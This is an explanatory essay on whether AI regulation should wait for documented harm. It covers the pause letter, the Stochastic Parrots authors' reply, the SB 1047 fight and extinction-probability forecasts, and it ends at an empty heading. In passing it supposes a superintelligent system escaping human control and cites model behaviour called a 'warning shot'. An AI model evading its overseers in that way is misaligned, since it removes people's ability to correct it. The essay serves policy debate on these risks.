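# Early Forecasts of Generative AI Harms and the Demand for Documented Harm

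## The dispute and its terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video. People who study its dangers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before restricting it. Some warn that advanced AI could cause mass death or permanently escape human control. Others, who study what AI already does to workers, minorities and the public's sources of information, object that these warnings are speculative. Yet several of these critics had earlier published warnings about fake sexual images, machine-made misinformation, exploited labour and a web full of unreliable text, when there was still little evidence to cite.

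A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and can produce new material of the same kind. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists text, images, audio and video among the outputs. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, works on text. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A deepfake is a picture, recording or video, usually made with a generative model, that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something.

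### The pause letter and the reply

The disagreement reached the newspapers in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols strict enough to make the systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.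 The letter received 31,810 signatures.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require stronger justification for that confidence. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the letter did not base its request for a pause on harm that had already happened.

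The institute cited a dozen works in a footnote to its claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The first, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), criticised the race to build ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's lead authors, was furious. In a post reproduced in *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, by the digital-ethics writer Axbom, she said that the paper makes nearly the opposite point: one of the biggest harms of language models comes from people claiming that the models have human-competitive intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that citing someone means only that "they're endorsing that sentence". This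 defence was weak because Gebru rejected the sentence for which her paper was cited.

On 31 March the paper's four listed authors (Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell) replied to the open letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms of "so-called AI" as "real and present" and traces them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The authors asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they listed: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", an explosion of synthetic media that endangers the information ecosystem, and the concentration of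 power in a few hands. They also rejected the letter's premise that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build, and described the race to larger systems as a set of decisions that companies make for profit and could make differently.

The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four authors endorsed several of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations, including watermarking, and wrote that "it is indeed time to act". They rejected the reason given for acting, which they called "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff answered the charge that it neglected present harms. They listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and environmental degradation as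 harms AI already causes, and described the two sets of problems as "not mutually exclusive challenges".

No general pause followed. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) instead cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. Neither side has softened its position since. In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' own warnings about their products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

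### The people on each side

Harms critics are researchers and advocates who study the harms AI does through existing institutions, companies and users. The best-known of them wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also objected that the pause letter dwelt on speculative threats and offered nothing against careless misinformation, leaks of personal data or the unpaid use of artists' work, Fortune (2023) reported. The group also includes campaigners. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* presents a 2023 letter whose signers, including Gebru, wrote that they had experienced the harms of these technologies "firsthand".

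Many of the researchers meet at FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. In a 2023 statement, its executive committee and more than 250 members told policymakers that their research "has long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems". They were claiming credit for forecasting harms, which is in some tension with an objection to speculation.

A catastrophe forecast is a prediction that advanced AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual example is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which Goudarzi (2023) quotes in full. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it. They gave no date or probability, so the statement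 is a forecast only in a loose sense.

The camps overlap. Andrew Critch, Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy signed both the FAccT statement and the pause letter. Not everyone who signed the letter expected a catastrophe. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Most of these did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Those who replied may not be typical signatories, but their answers show that a signature is poor evidence of what someone predicts.

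### What counts as documented

Under the documented-harm rule, restrictions on AI are justified only by harm that has already been recorded. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer vision researcher who signed the pause letter, described the attitude behind the rule to Struckman and Kupiec. He said that consequences are hard to anticipate, so many people in software take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". Another signatory, Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, raised the standard worry about this view. He said that developers usually release something, watch what goes wrong and revise, but with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

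How much the rule forbids depends on what "recorded" means, and people use the word for at least four grades of evidence, called here the levels of documentation. The weakest is a demonstrated capability, meaning that somebody has shown, usually in a laboratory, that a system can do the harmful thing. A recorded case is an identifiable instance of a system doing harm outside the laboratory. A measured prevalence is an estimate of how often this happens. A measured effect on people or society is an estimate of the resulting damage beyond what would have happened anyway. The lead time of a forecast is the interval between its publication and the date its harm reached a given level, so one forecast can have four lead times.

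To illustrate the difference, suppose that in January 2021 a researcher warns that image generators will let drivers fake photographs of car damage and claim on their insurance. The evidence then arrives as follows.

| Level of documentation | What turns up in the invented case | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | A laboratory makes pictures of dented doors that fool professional claims assessors | March 2022 | 14 months |
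| Recorded case | A court convicts a driver who sent his insurer a generated photograph | November 2023 | 34 months |
| Measured prevalence | Auditors check 10,000 randomly chosen claims and find generated pictures in 2% | June 2025 | 53 months |
| Measured effect | Economists find that the fraud has added £9 to the average yearly premium, beyond what older tricks would have cost | September 2026 | 68 months |

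Two officials discussing the warning in the summer of 2024 could accept the same facts and still disagree about whether the harm was documented. One who wanted a recorded case before acting would say it was, because there had been a conviction, while a colleague who wanted to know how common the fraud was would call the warning speculative, because nobody had counted the cases. They would be applying different standards of evidence, and unless they said so, they would keep accusing each other of ignoring the facts.

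A forecast can be right at one level and wrong at the next. The auditors might have found three fakes in 10,000 claims, or the economists might have found that dishonest drivers had switched from old photographs to generated ones, with no change in premiums. Either way, the 2023 conviction would still be a recorded case, but the forecast of a serious problem would look poor.

Catastrophe forecasts have some documentation on this scale, in the form of a demonstrated capability. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute cited researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. But the laboratory in the insurance example demonstrated the very act that the forecaster had predicted, whereas designing a molecule on a computer is only one of many steps toward mass death. Most of the argument about catastrophe concerns the remaining steps.

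### Three claims that run together

When a harms critic calls a catastrophe forecast speculative, the critic may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different answer.

One claim is about priority, and holds that present harms deserve attention, money and regulators' time ahead of distant ones. Mitchell made this claim when she told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, made much the same claim, backing the DAIR statement and asking for regulation that protects people "now". Somebody can hold this view and still think a catastrophe fairly likely. The Future of Life Institute and others reply that governments can address both. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who signed the FAccT statement, cited a working group's view that present harms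 and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warrant urgent attention, as VentureBeat reported.

Another claim is that catastrophe forecasts lack evidence. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They say that people who predict disaster rely on "junk science" from corporate laboratories, and that outsiders cannot test OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 because the company will not describe its training data. This judgement applies only to one body of work. Better work could overturn it, and other forecasts may have better support.

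The third claim, the documented-harm rule itself, is by far the strongest. It applies to every warning, and no argument, however good, can satisfy it until somebody has recorded the harm. It would also apply to Bender and Hanna's own prediction, in the same article, that the longer the "synthetic text spill" continues, the harder it will be to find trustworthy sources.

The three positions lead to different responses to the car insurance warning as it stood in 2021. A regulator who believes only that present harms should take priority would address it after frauds that were already under way. One who believes only that catastrophe forecasts lack evidence would have no view about it, since it did not predict a catastrophe. A regulator who follows the documented-harm rule would have to refuse any restriction, even if the researcher's reasoning was flawless and the precaution imposed almost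 no burden.

The four researchers who wrote the DAIR statement probably do not hold the rule in this strict form. In their 2021 paper, they asked developers of systems that mimic humans to model the consequences in advance "in order to block foreseeable harm" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Mitchell has since argued in Time that an ethical developer works out a system's foreseeable uses, including malicious ones, while the system is still an idea. *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, includes a section titled "Due Diligence and Foresight" (Mitchell, 2024).

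The demand for documented harm still matters to the dispute, partly because some policy researchers and officials require such harm before they will regulate, and partly because calling a harm "speculative" tends to imply the demand without stating it. The magazine titled the print version of Bender and Hanna's article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Taken literally, the title means that harms are a distraction because they are theoretical, but all of the critics' own early warnings were once theoretical too.

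The dispute raises two questions. The first is whether the harms critics' own forecasts refute the documented-harm rule. The second is whether those forecasts differ in kind from forecasts of catastrophe, so that correctly predicting harms from deepfakes or misinformation does not make a prediction of extinction more credible.

Defenders of the rule hold that governments should restrict AI only in response to documented harm, because forecasts are too often wrong and restrictions have drawbacks too. Their opponents reply that early critics of AI foresaw real harms before there was evidence of them, and that a rule that would have meant ignoring their warnings must be a bad one. A third position is that early action makes sense when the harm can be traced from systems, companies and motives that can already be observed, and that forecasts of catastrophe fail this test. Someone can hold this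 third position and also reject the rule, and the four authors' own writings seem to put them roughly there.

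## The case for acting only on documented harm

The best case for acting only on documented harm begins with past forecasts of what technologies would do to society, some of which failed. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who favours anticipating AI's harms, concedes much of this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Writers warned in 2001 and again in 2011 that the internet and its recommendation algorithms would trap people in echo chambers, but the effects turned out to be far more complicated. Shoshana Zuboff feared that targeted advertising would let technology companies steer people like puppets, but research has found that it has modest effects, if any. Lazar thinks these forecasters inferred what a technology would do from what it could do, forgetting that people use new tools in ways nobody planned. Because his examples are selected, they show that confident warnings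 can fail but not how often they do.

A restriction burdens people from the day it takes effect. If a government forbids companies to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run and alter the model), small firms and university researchers lose access whether or not the predicted harm would ever have come. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add an argument about legitimacy. They write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who restrict open models owe the people affected an explanation they could accept.

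Officials who demand evidence of harm can also demand evidence of promised benefits. They can ask for proof that a model will cure diseases as well as proof that it will help terrorists, and a company gains nothing from them by boasting that its product is dangerously powerful.

Defenders of acting only on documented harm can argue that officials cannot reliably tell good forecasts from bad ones until afterwards. Following this rule means ignoring some good warnings in order to avoid acting on many bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often warnings come true and how much damage a late response allows, so the rule is hardest to defend where the damage is permanent.

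### Nordmann's "if and then"

Attention is limited too, and the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann based a critique on that fact in *If and Then* (2007). He criticised both enthusiasts and opponents of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, for debating immortality and machines that read thoughts.

An if-and-then statement begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. Along the way, the speaker begins to treat the technology as more than a possibility. Nordmann's plainest example concerns ageing. One can legitimately say that if we could ever halt ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates shortened this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder. The shorter version implies a duty to support the research today,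 even though nobody had supplied new evidence that ageing can be halted.

Extrapolated trends make the slide easier. In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain implant at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that nothing in this trend led from spelling by concentration to transmitting thoughts. Ethical concern, he wrote, "must not be squandered on incredible futures". He thought it should be directed at techniques such as deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes were already changing patients' movements and moods.

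Nordmann also criticized an early argument about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann answered that Bostrom was treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as reason enough to take it seriously.

Nordmann's objection applies to a common argument about catastrophe, which holds that governments must act this year because a superintelligent system could kill everyone if it escaped human control. That conclusion needs a further premise about how likely the escape is. Some people who fear catastrophe supply one, arguing that the outcome would be so bad that even a small probability justifies preparing for it. The objection doesn't apply to them, because they acknowledge that the escape is hypothetical, but they do have to defend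 the probability.

Nordmann did not hold the documented-harm rule. His model of a well-founded worry was global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He accepted that there are "reasonable extrapolations", and suggested that one sign of them is that the scenario underpins research somebody is already funding. By that test, the "if" about very capable AI is much less fanciful now than it was in 2007, because large companies are openly spending money to build it, though the "then" still needs its own support. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning against speculative ethics while insisting that the ethics of nanotechnology was important.

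### Who holds which version

Calls for evidence in American AI policy multiplied in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047. This California bill would have required developers of the largest models, and the firms supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have set up a state board to oversee them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of the people making these calls side by side, and argues that too high a standard makes the needed evidence harder to gather. The people quoted differ a good deal in their original texts over how long a government should wait before acting.

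Martin Casado comes closest to the strict rule. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and so has a stake in how governments regulate it. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, prepared for a Senate forum, Casado (2023) complained that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data". A year later, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) proposed that governments depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk usually means the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Casado defines it more narrowly, as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change of policy. Under his definition, a program that made an old kind of fraud ten times as common might not qualify. As examples of false alarms, he cited GPT-2, an early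 OpenAI model that many people called too dangerous to release, and the fear that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election.

Even Casado does not say that somebody must be hurt before legislators act. He asks for "real, thorough research on marginal risk", which could in principle come from a laboratory. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, his firm, a16z, also supports enforcing existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law against people who break it with AI, and asks for evidence only before new laws. But Casado never says how well the risk must be understood, so a legislator could use his test to refuse new rules indefinitely.

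Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to a single bill in a letter of 7 August 2024 to its author, the state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. For the first claim she cited a paper on open models led by Kapoor, one of the harms critics. She wanted rules against "demonstrable" risks, which is a looser word than "documented" because a laboratory can demonstrate a risk before anyone suffers from it. She also complained that there were not yet standardised tests to tell a developer whether a model could cause a "critical harm". After the bill failed, she said that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking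 Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

Several of Lofgren's objections to the bill were themselves forecasts of harm. She predicted that developers would stop releasing models openly once they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. Her one documented example was Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe because of the rules there. Anyone who dismisses undocumented harm from AI but counts undocumented harm from regulation applies the standard to only one side.

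Lofgren was also describing the evidence of August 2024, and anyone who adopts her test has to apply it again as the evidence changes. Senator Scott Wiener has since joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling the behaviour of some AI models a "warning shot", according to his office. In other words, they see it as a precursor, a small or partial instance of a predicted harm that appears before the full harm. Lofgren did not address in her letter whether a precursor makes a risk demonstrable.

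Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, but he flatly rejected the strict rule, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He endorsed "proactive guardrails" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main complaint was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them, so a small but dangerous model could escape it. He also asked for "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which would be a forecast drawn from measured trends. Senator Scott Wiener, in a reply published by his office, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Both men accepted that governments may act before a disaster, but they disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough.

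Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers had published a more qualified standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They did not define "highly committal", so it is unclear whether compulsory safety tests would count. They set no such requirement for other measures. They wanted more transparency from developers and a system of early warning, because they expected that much more powerful and risky models would probably arrive soon. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance which responses would follow from particular conditions, including "specific model capabilities". Under that blueprint, a demonstrated capability, the lowest level of documentation, could be enough to trigger a response.

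The same seventeen, joined by three others, went further in 2025 and recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Not all of them mean records of injury when they ask for evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. The newsletter Transformer interpreted the wave of calls for evidence-based policy differently, as saying that governments should leave catastrophic risk alone until more is known. That may describe how some opponents of SB 1047 used the phrase, but Bommasani and his co-authors asked for preparations to begin at once.

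### Probabilities without data

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, make a narrower argument. They question the basis for the probabilities of human extinction from AI that supporters of strong measures often cite. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are little help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, which nobody has ever observed, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI.

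The only basis left for these forecasts is personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with training and strong records in predicting world events, was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade one another.

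A good track record is not enough to decide which forecaster to believe, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ only on very rare events, and each difference barely changes their scores. To be 95% sure of ranking the first above the second, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

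This objection is strong against quoting "10%" in a law's preamble, but weaker against an argument that uses no number and instead traces how a particular system could cause a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

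A reader who commented on the essay made the fair point that people who cannot estimate the risk also cannot be sure that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on their claim that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter placed that burden on the developers, and forecasting data will not resolve that disagreement.

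### Where the harms critics stand

None of the leading harms critics states the strict rule in the texts that made their side of the dispute known. They claim there only that present harms come first or that catastrophe forecasts lack evidence. Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, a signatory of the FAccT statement, come closest. Both put their names to a proposal by Bommasani and colleagues that set a high standard for "highly committal policy" but also asked for early warning of harms that had not happened. Refuting the strict rule therefore does not refute these critics' stated positions, though it does count against anyone who dismisses a warning just for being "speculative".

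Officials have meanwhile demanded evidence of the harms that the critics themselves focus on. Jacob Helberg, a former adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, was Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs in August 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Casper and colleagues quote him as calling action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist" and saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. He has also called fears of mass job losses overhyped, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025). When Representative Ayanna Pressley introduced a bill against discrimination by algorithms, the conservative site Townhall published a commentary, *Introducing the AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), with the subtitle "Solving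 Imaginary Problems With Terrible Solutions".

Helberg's word "massive" raises the requirement from a recorded case to a high measured prevalence. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* reports that Derek Mobley, a job applicant, received rejections within hours from employers that used Workday's hiring software, and that he suspects its algorithms discriminated against him by age, race and mental health. If he proves it, there will be a recorded case, but one man's experience would not be massive evidence. The estimate in the same article that 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring would not meet the requirement either, because it measures how many companies use such software, not how many applicants the software treats unfairly.

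Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that Helberg applied the standard badly. Lofgren also demanded evidence and found plenty on the same subject. An official who dismisses recorded discrimination would dismiss a forecast of it even more readily, so abandoning the demand for evidence would not help the victims. Legislators would help them by stating beforehand what level of documentation they require, so that nobody can raise the requirement once the cases come in.

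That reply does not cover harms that early warnings have already reduced. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that algorithmic discrimination has been milder than the research literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed biases early, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst systems. If he is right, the record of harm is thin partly because people acted before the harm was documented, and a government that stopped acting because the record was thin would risk bringing the harm back. His explanation is hard to test, since nobody can examine the systems that companies would otherwise have released. Defenders of the rule can also say, with some justification, that any forecaster whose prediction fails could offer the same excuse.

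## The case that the critics' own forecasts refute the rule

The documented-harm rule applies to every warning about AI, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Opponents of the rule look for one in the early work of the harms critics themselves.

1. Harms critics warned about generative AI before anyone had recorded the harms in question.
2. Some of these warnings were well founded when the critics made them.
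3. It would have been reasonable to act on those warnings straight away.
4. The documented-harm rule would have forbidden any restriction at that point.
5. A rule that forbids reasonable action is wrong, so the documented-harm rule is wrong.

The argument depends on how good the reasons for a warning were when it was published, not on whether the warning came true. An engineer who finds cracks in a dam gives the town below good reason to act even if the dam holds, while a fortune-teller who correctly predicts the flood gives it none. Opponents of the rule can pick their best examples without weakening the argument, though doing so would be a serious fault in an estimate of how often warnings come true.

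### The 2021 paper as a forecast

Bender and colleagues presented "Stochastic Parrots" in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Journalists were already writing about a draft in December 2020, and Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google over the dispute about it. The paper deals with text and does not discuss faked pictures or video. Bender and colleagues called a language model a stochastic (random) parrot because they held that it stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. But people who read a fluent sentence automatically picture somebody who meant it, and many of the paper's warnings follow from that mismatch.

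"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses "we foresee" only once, about models reproducing and amplifying the biases in their training text. Elsewhere it describes risks, usually with an "if" or a "could". For instance, if extremists filled their message boards with generated posts, possible recruits would feel surrounded by like-minded people, and violence might follow. The paper gives no dates or probabilities for these risks, so they are forecasts in the same loose sense as the one-sentence statement on extinction.

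| Warning | Evidence the authors cited | Level of documentation in early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will reproduce and amplify bias | Tests in which several models produced stereotypes, and one in which Google's BERT linked disability with negative words | Demonstrated capability |
| Models will produce abusive text | Tests in which models like GPT-3 wrote toxic sentences after harmless prompts | Demonstrated capability |
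| Extremists could recruit with generated posts | Two researchers got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist | Demonstrated capability, for the writing only |
| Outsiders could extract personal data from a model | Researchers did so, and found larger models more vulnerable | Demonstrated capability |
| Fluent mistranslations could cause real harm | Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" | Recorded case |

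Only some of the critics' warnings, therefore, came before there was documentation. The arrest had already been in the news since 2017. The authors cited no estimate of how often any of the five harms occurred or how much damage it did.

The warning about bias is the best candidate for a counterexample, because Bender and her three co-authors could support nearly every step of it. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, and a survey had found that two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Tests had shown that models trained on text from the web repeat stereotypes, and psychologists had studied how stereotypes affect the people who encounter them. It was still uncertain whether people would publish enough machine-written text for this to matter, and on that point the four relied on watching the companies. Bender recalled in Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021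 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) that all the big firms already seemed to be betting on scale when they began writing the paper.

The authors' general point about fluent text covers the danger of a model confidently stating invented facts, but they did not apply it to an ordinary person asking a chatbot an ordinary question. When they pictured somebody asking a model for advice on avoiding tax, they imagined a user who knew that the answer was not credible and treated it as a clue for further searching. Two years later, in an interview quoted by VentureBeat, Sam Altman said he warned people about confidently stated invented facts more than anything else.

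### What the authors asked for

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to act before there was a record of harm. They recommended pre-mortems, exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They also wanted developers to identify the people a model might affect and to collect no more training data than they could document. They argued for doing all this early because researchers who are committed to an idea are less likely to change course when shown evidence of possible harm. If they are right, then by the time harm has been documented, the people who must act on the evidence have reasons to resist it.

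In their conclusion they called work on synthetic human behaviour a "bright line". The phrase usually suggests a prohibition, but they would allow such work if developers first understood and modelled its effects on society. They went further on size, urging the field to back off from ever larger language models. They anticipated the objection that this might deprive deaf people of better automatic captions. They replied that researchers could improve speech recognition in other ways, or keep the large models for that purpose and watermark any text the models generated.

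Nearly all of this advice was for researchers. About law, the authors only asked whether any policy could effectively regulate the use of these models. This leaves the argument against the documented-harm rule incomplete, because the rule limits what governments may impose and does not stop a laboratory from taking advice. Anyone who uses the paper as a counterexample has to propose a legal restriction to go with it. A plausible one is a hypothetical 2021 law requiring developers to publish a description of their training data.

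### The authors' later verdicts

At an anniversary event the authors held in March 2023, Mitchell said that "we hit on a lot of the things that are happening now", VentureBeat reported. She remembered feeling that they had to publish at once, because language models were about to take off and there was still nothing to cite on their harms. That last claim is a slight exaggeration, since the paper cites well over a hundred works, several of them on biased or abusive output.

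On its web page for *Stochastic Parrots Day*, DAIR claims that many of the harms in the paper "and more" have occurred. Its first example is the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content. But Gebru admitted at the event that she had not foreseen this at all, so it belongs under "and more" and the paper deserves no credit for predicting it. The page's other example, an engineer who claimed that chatbots are sentient, is closer to the text, because the authors had warned that fluent output could mislead researchers as well as the public.

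Bender and Mitchell admitted other gaps to Tech Brew. Bender had not necessarily foreseen how far language models would move into search engines, although the paper mentions that a biased model could distort search results. Mitchell had expected rapid progress but not such popularity with the public.

DAIR's broader claim that many of the harms have occurred is hard to assess because the page gives only those two examples and no level of documentation. A measurable rise in extremism caused by generated posts would be a far bigger claim than a wrongful arrest, which had occurred before the authors began writing. Conditional warnings are also easy to defend afterwards, since a sentence that begins with "if" cannot turn out false unless its condition is met.

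### Lazar's four conditions

Even a perfect counterexample would not establish when looking ahead is worthwhile. Seth Lazar conceded much to the sceptics about past forecasts, but he still defends what he calls anticipatory ethics, the practice of identifying a technology's ethical problems before they arise and using the results to change the technology. He thinks it is especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries could spread through society soon after researchers make them, the best and worst outcomes differ greatly, and people can influence the result beforehand.

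Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that discoveries in AI spread so quickly. Lazar accepts that some uses will lag, but he points out that every part of society already runs on software from companies that build or finance the leading models. A new model can therefore reach billions of people through an update. Google's founders took about five years to bring their doctoral research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, new research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. As for influence, Lazar contrasts AI, where designers can build safeguards into a system, with human cloning, where ethicists can advise on whether to allow the work but cannot adjust the process.

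Language models met most of these conditions in early 2021. BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and within three years Google released Switch-C, which had 1.57 trillion. ChatGPT reached the public less than two years later. Developers could also change some things, such as how they chose their data. It would have been harder at the time to show that the possible outcomes differed greatly.

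Lazar's main example of successful foresight is the early warnings about discrimination by algorithms. Even if he is right that they reduced the damage, the example is weaker evidence against the documented-harm rule than it seems. In his account, researchers reduced the damage through their own studies and advocacy, and no government had to restrict anything because of a forecast, so a strict follower of the rule could have welcomed all of their work.

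### How much the argument refutes

If the law on describing training data had come before a legislature in 2021, defenders of the strict rule could have said that laboratory tests of biased output counted as documentation. The law would then have been acceptable, but only because they had lowered the standard to a demonstrated capability. The 2022 experiment in which a drug-design model came up with biochemical weapons also meets that standard, and few people who call catastrophe speculative would want to count it as documentation.

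They could also argue that officials cannot tell good warnings from bad ones. Whether that justifies ignoring every warning depends on how much it costs to act. In a hypothetical example, one warning in ten comes true. A disclosure law that costs £1 million each time, and prevents £20 million of damage when the warning is right, would cost £10 million over ten warnings and save £20 million. A ban that costs £50 million each time, and prevents £100 million of damage when the warning is right, would cost £500 million and save £100 million. Officials who cannot tell which warnings are good should therefore pass the disclosure law and refuse the ban, but under the strict rule they would have to refuse both.

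So this argument doesn't refute a high bar for burdensome measures, including the one that Bommasani and colleagues set for "highly committal policy". "Stochastic Parrots" shows why somebody might want such a bar. A law that followed its advice and stopped language models from growing would have been far more burdensome than a disclosure requirement. The paper supported that advice partly by doubting that larger models were bringing researchers any closer to general language understanding. By 2025 Lazar was describing general-purpose models that could generate almost any content a talented human could. People still argue about whether this counts as understanding, but a legislature that had relied on the paper's doubt would have badly underestimated what it was giving up.

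### "Science fiction" and the charge of inconsistency

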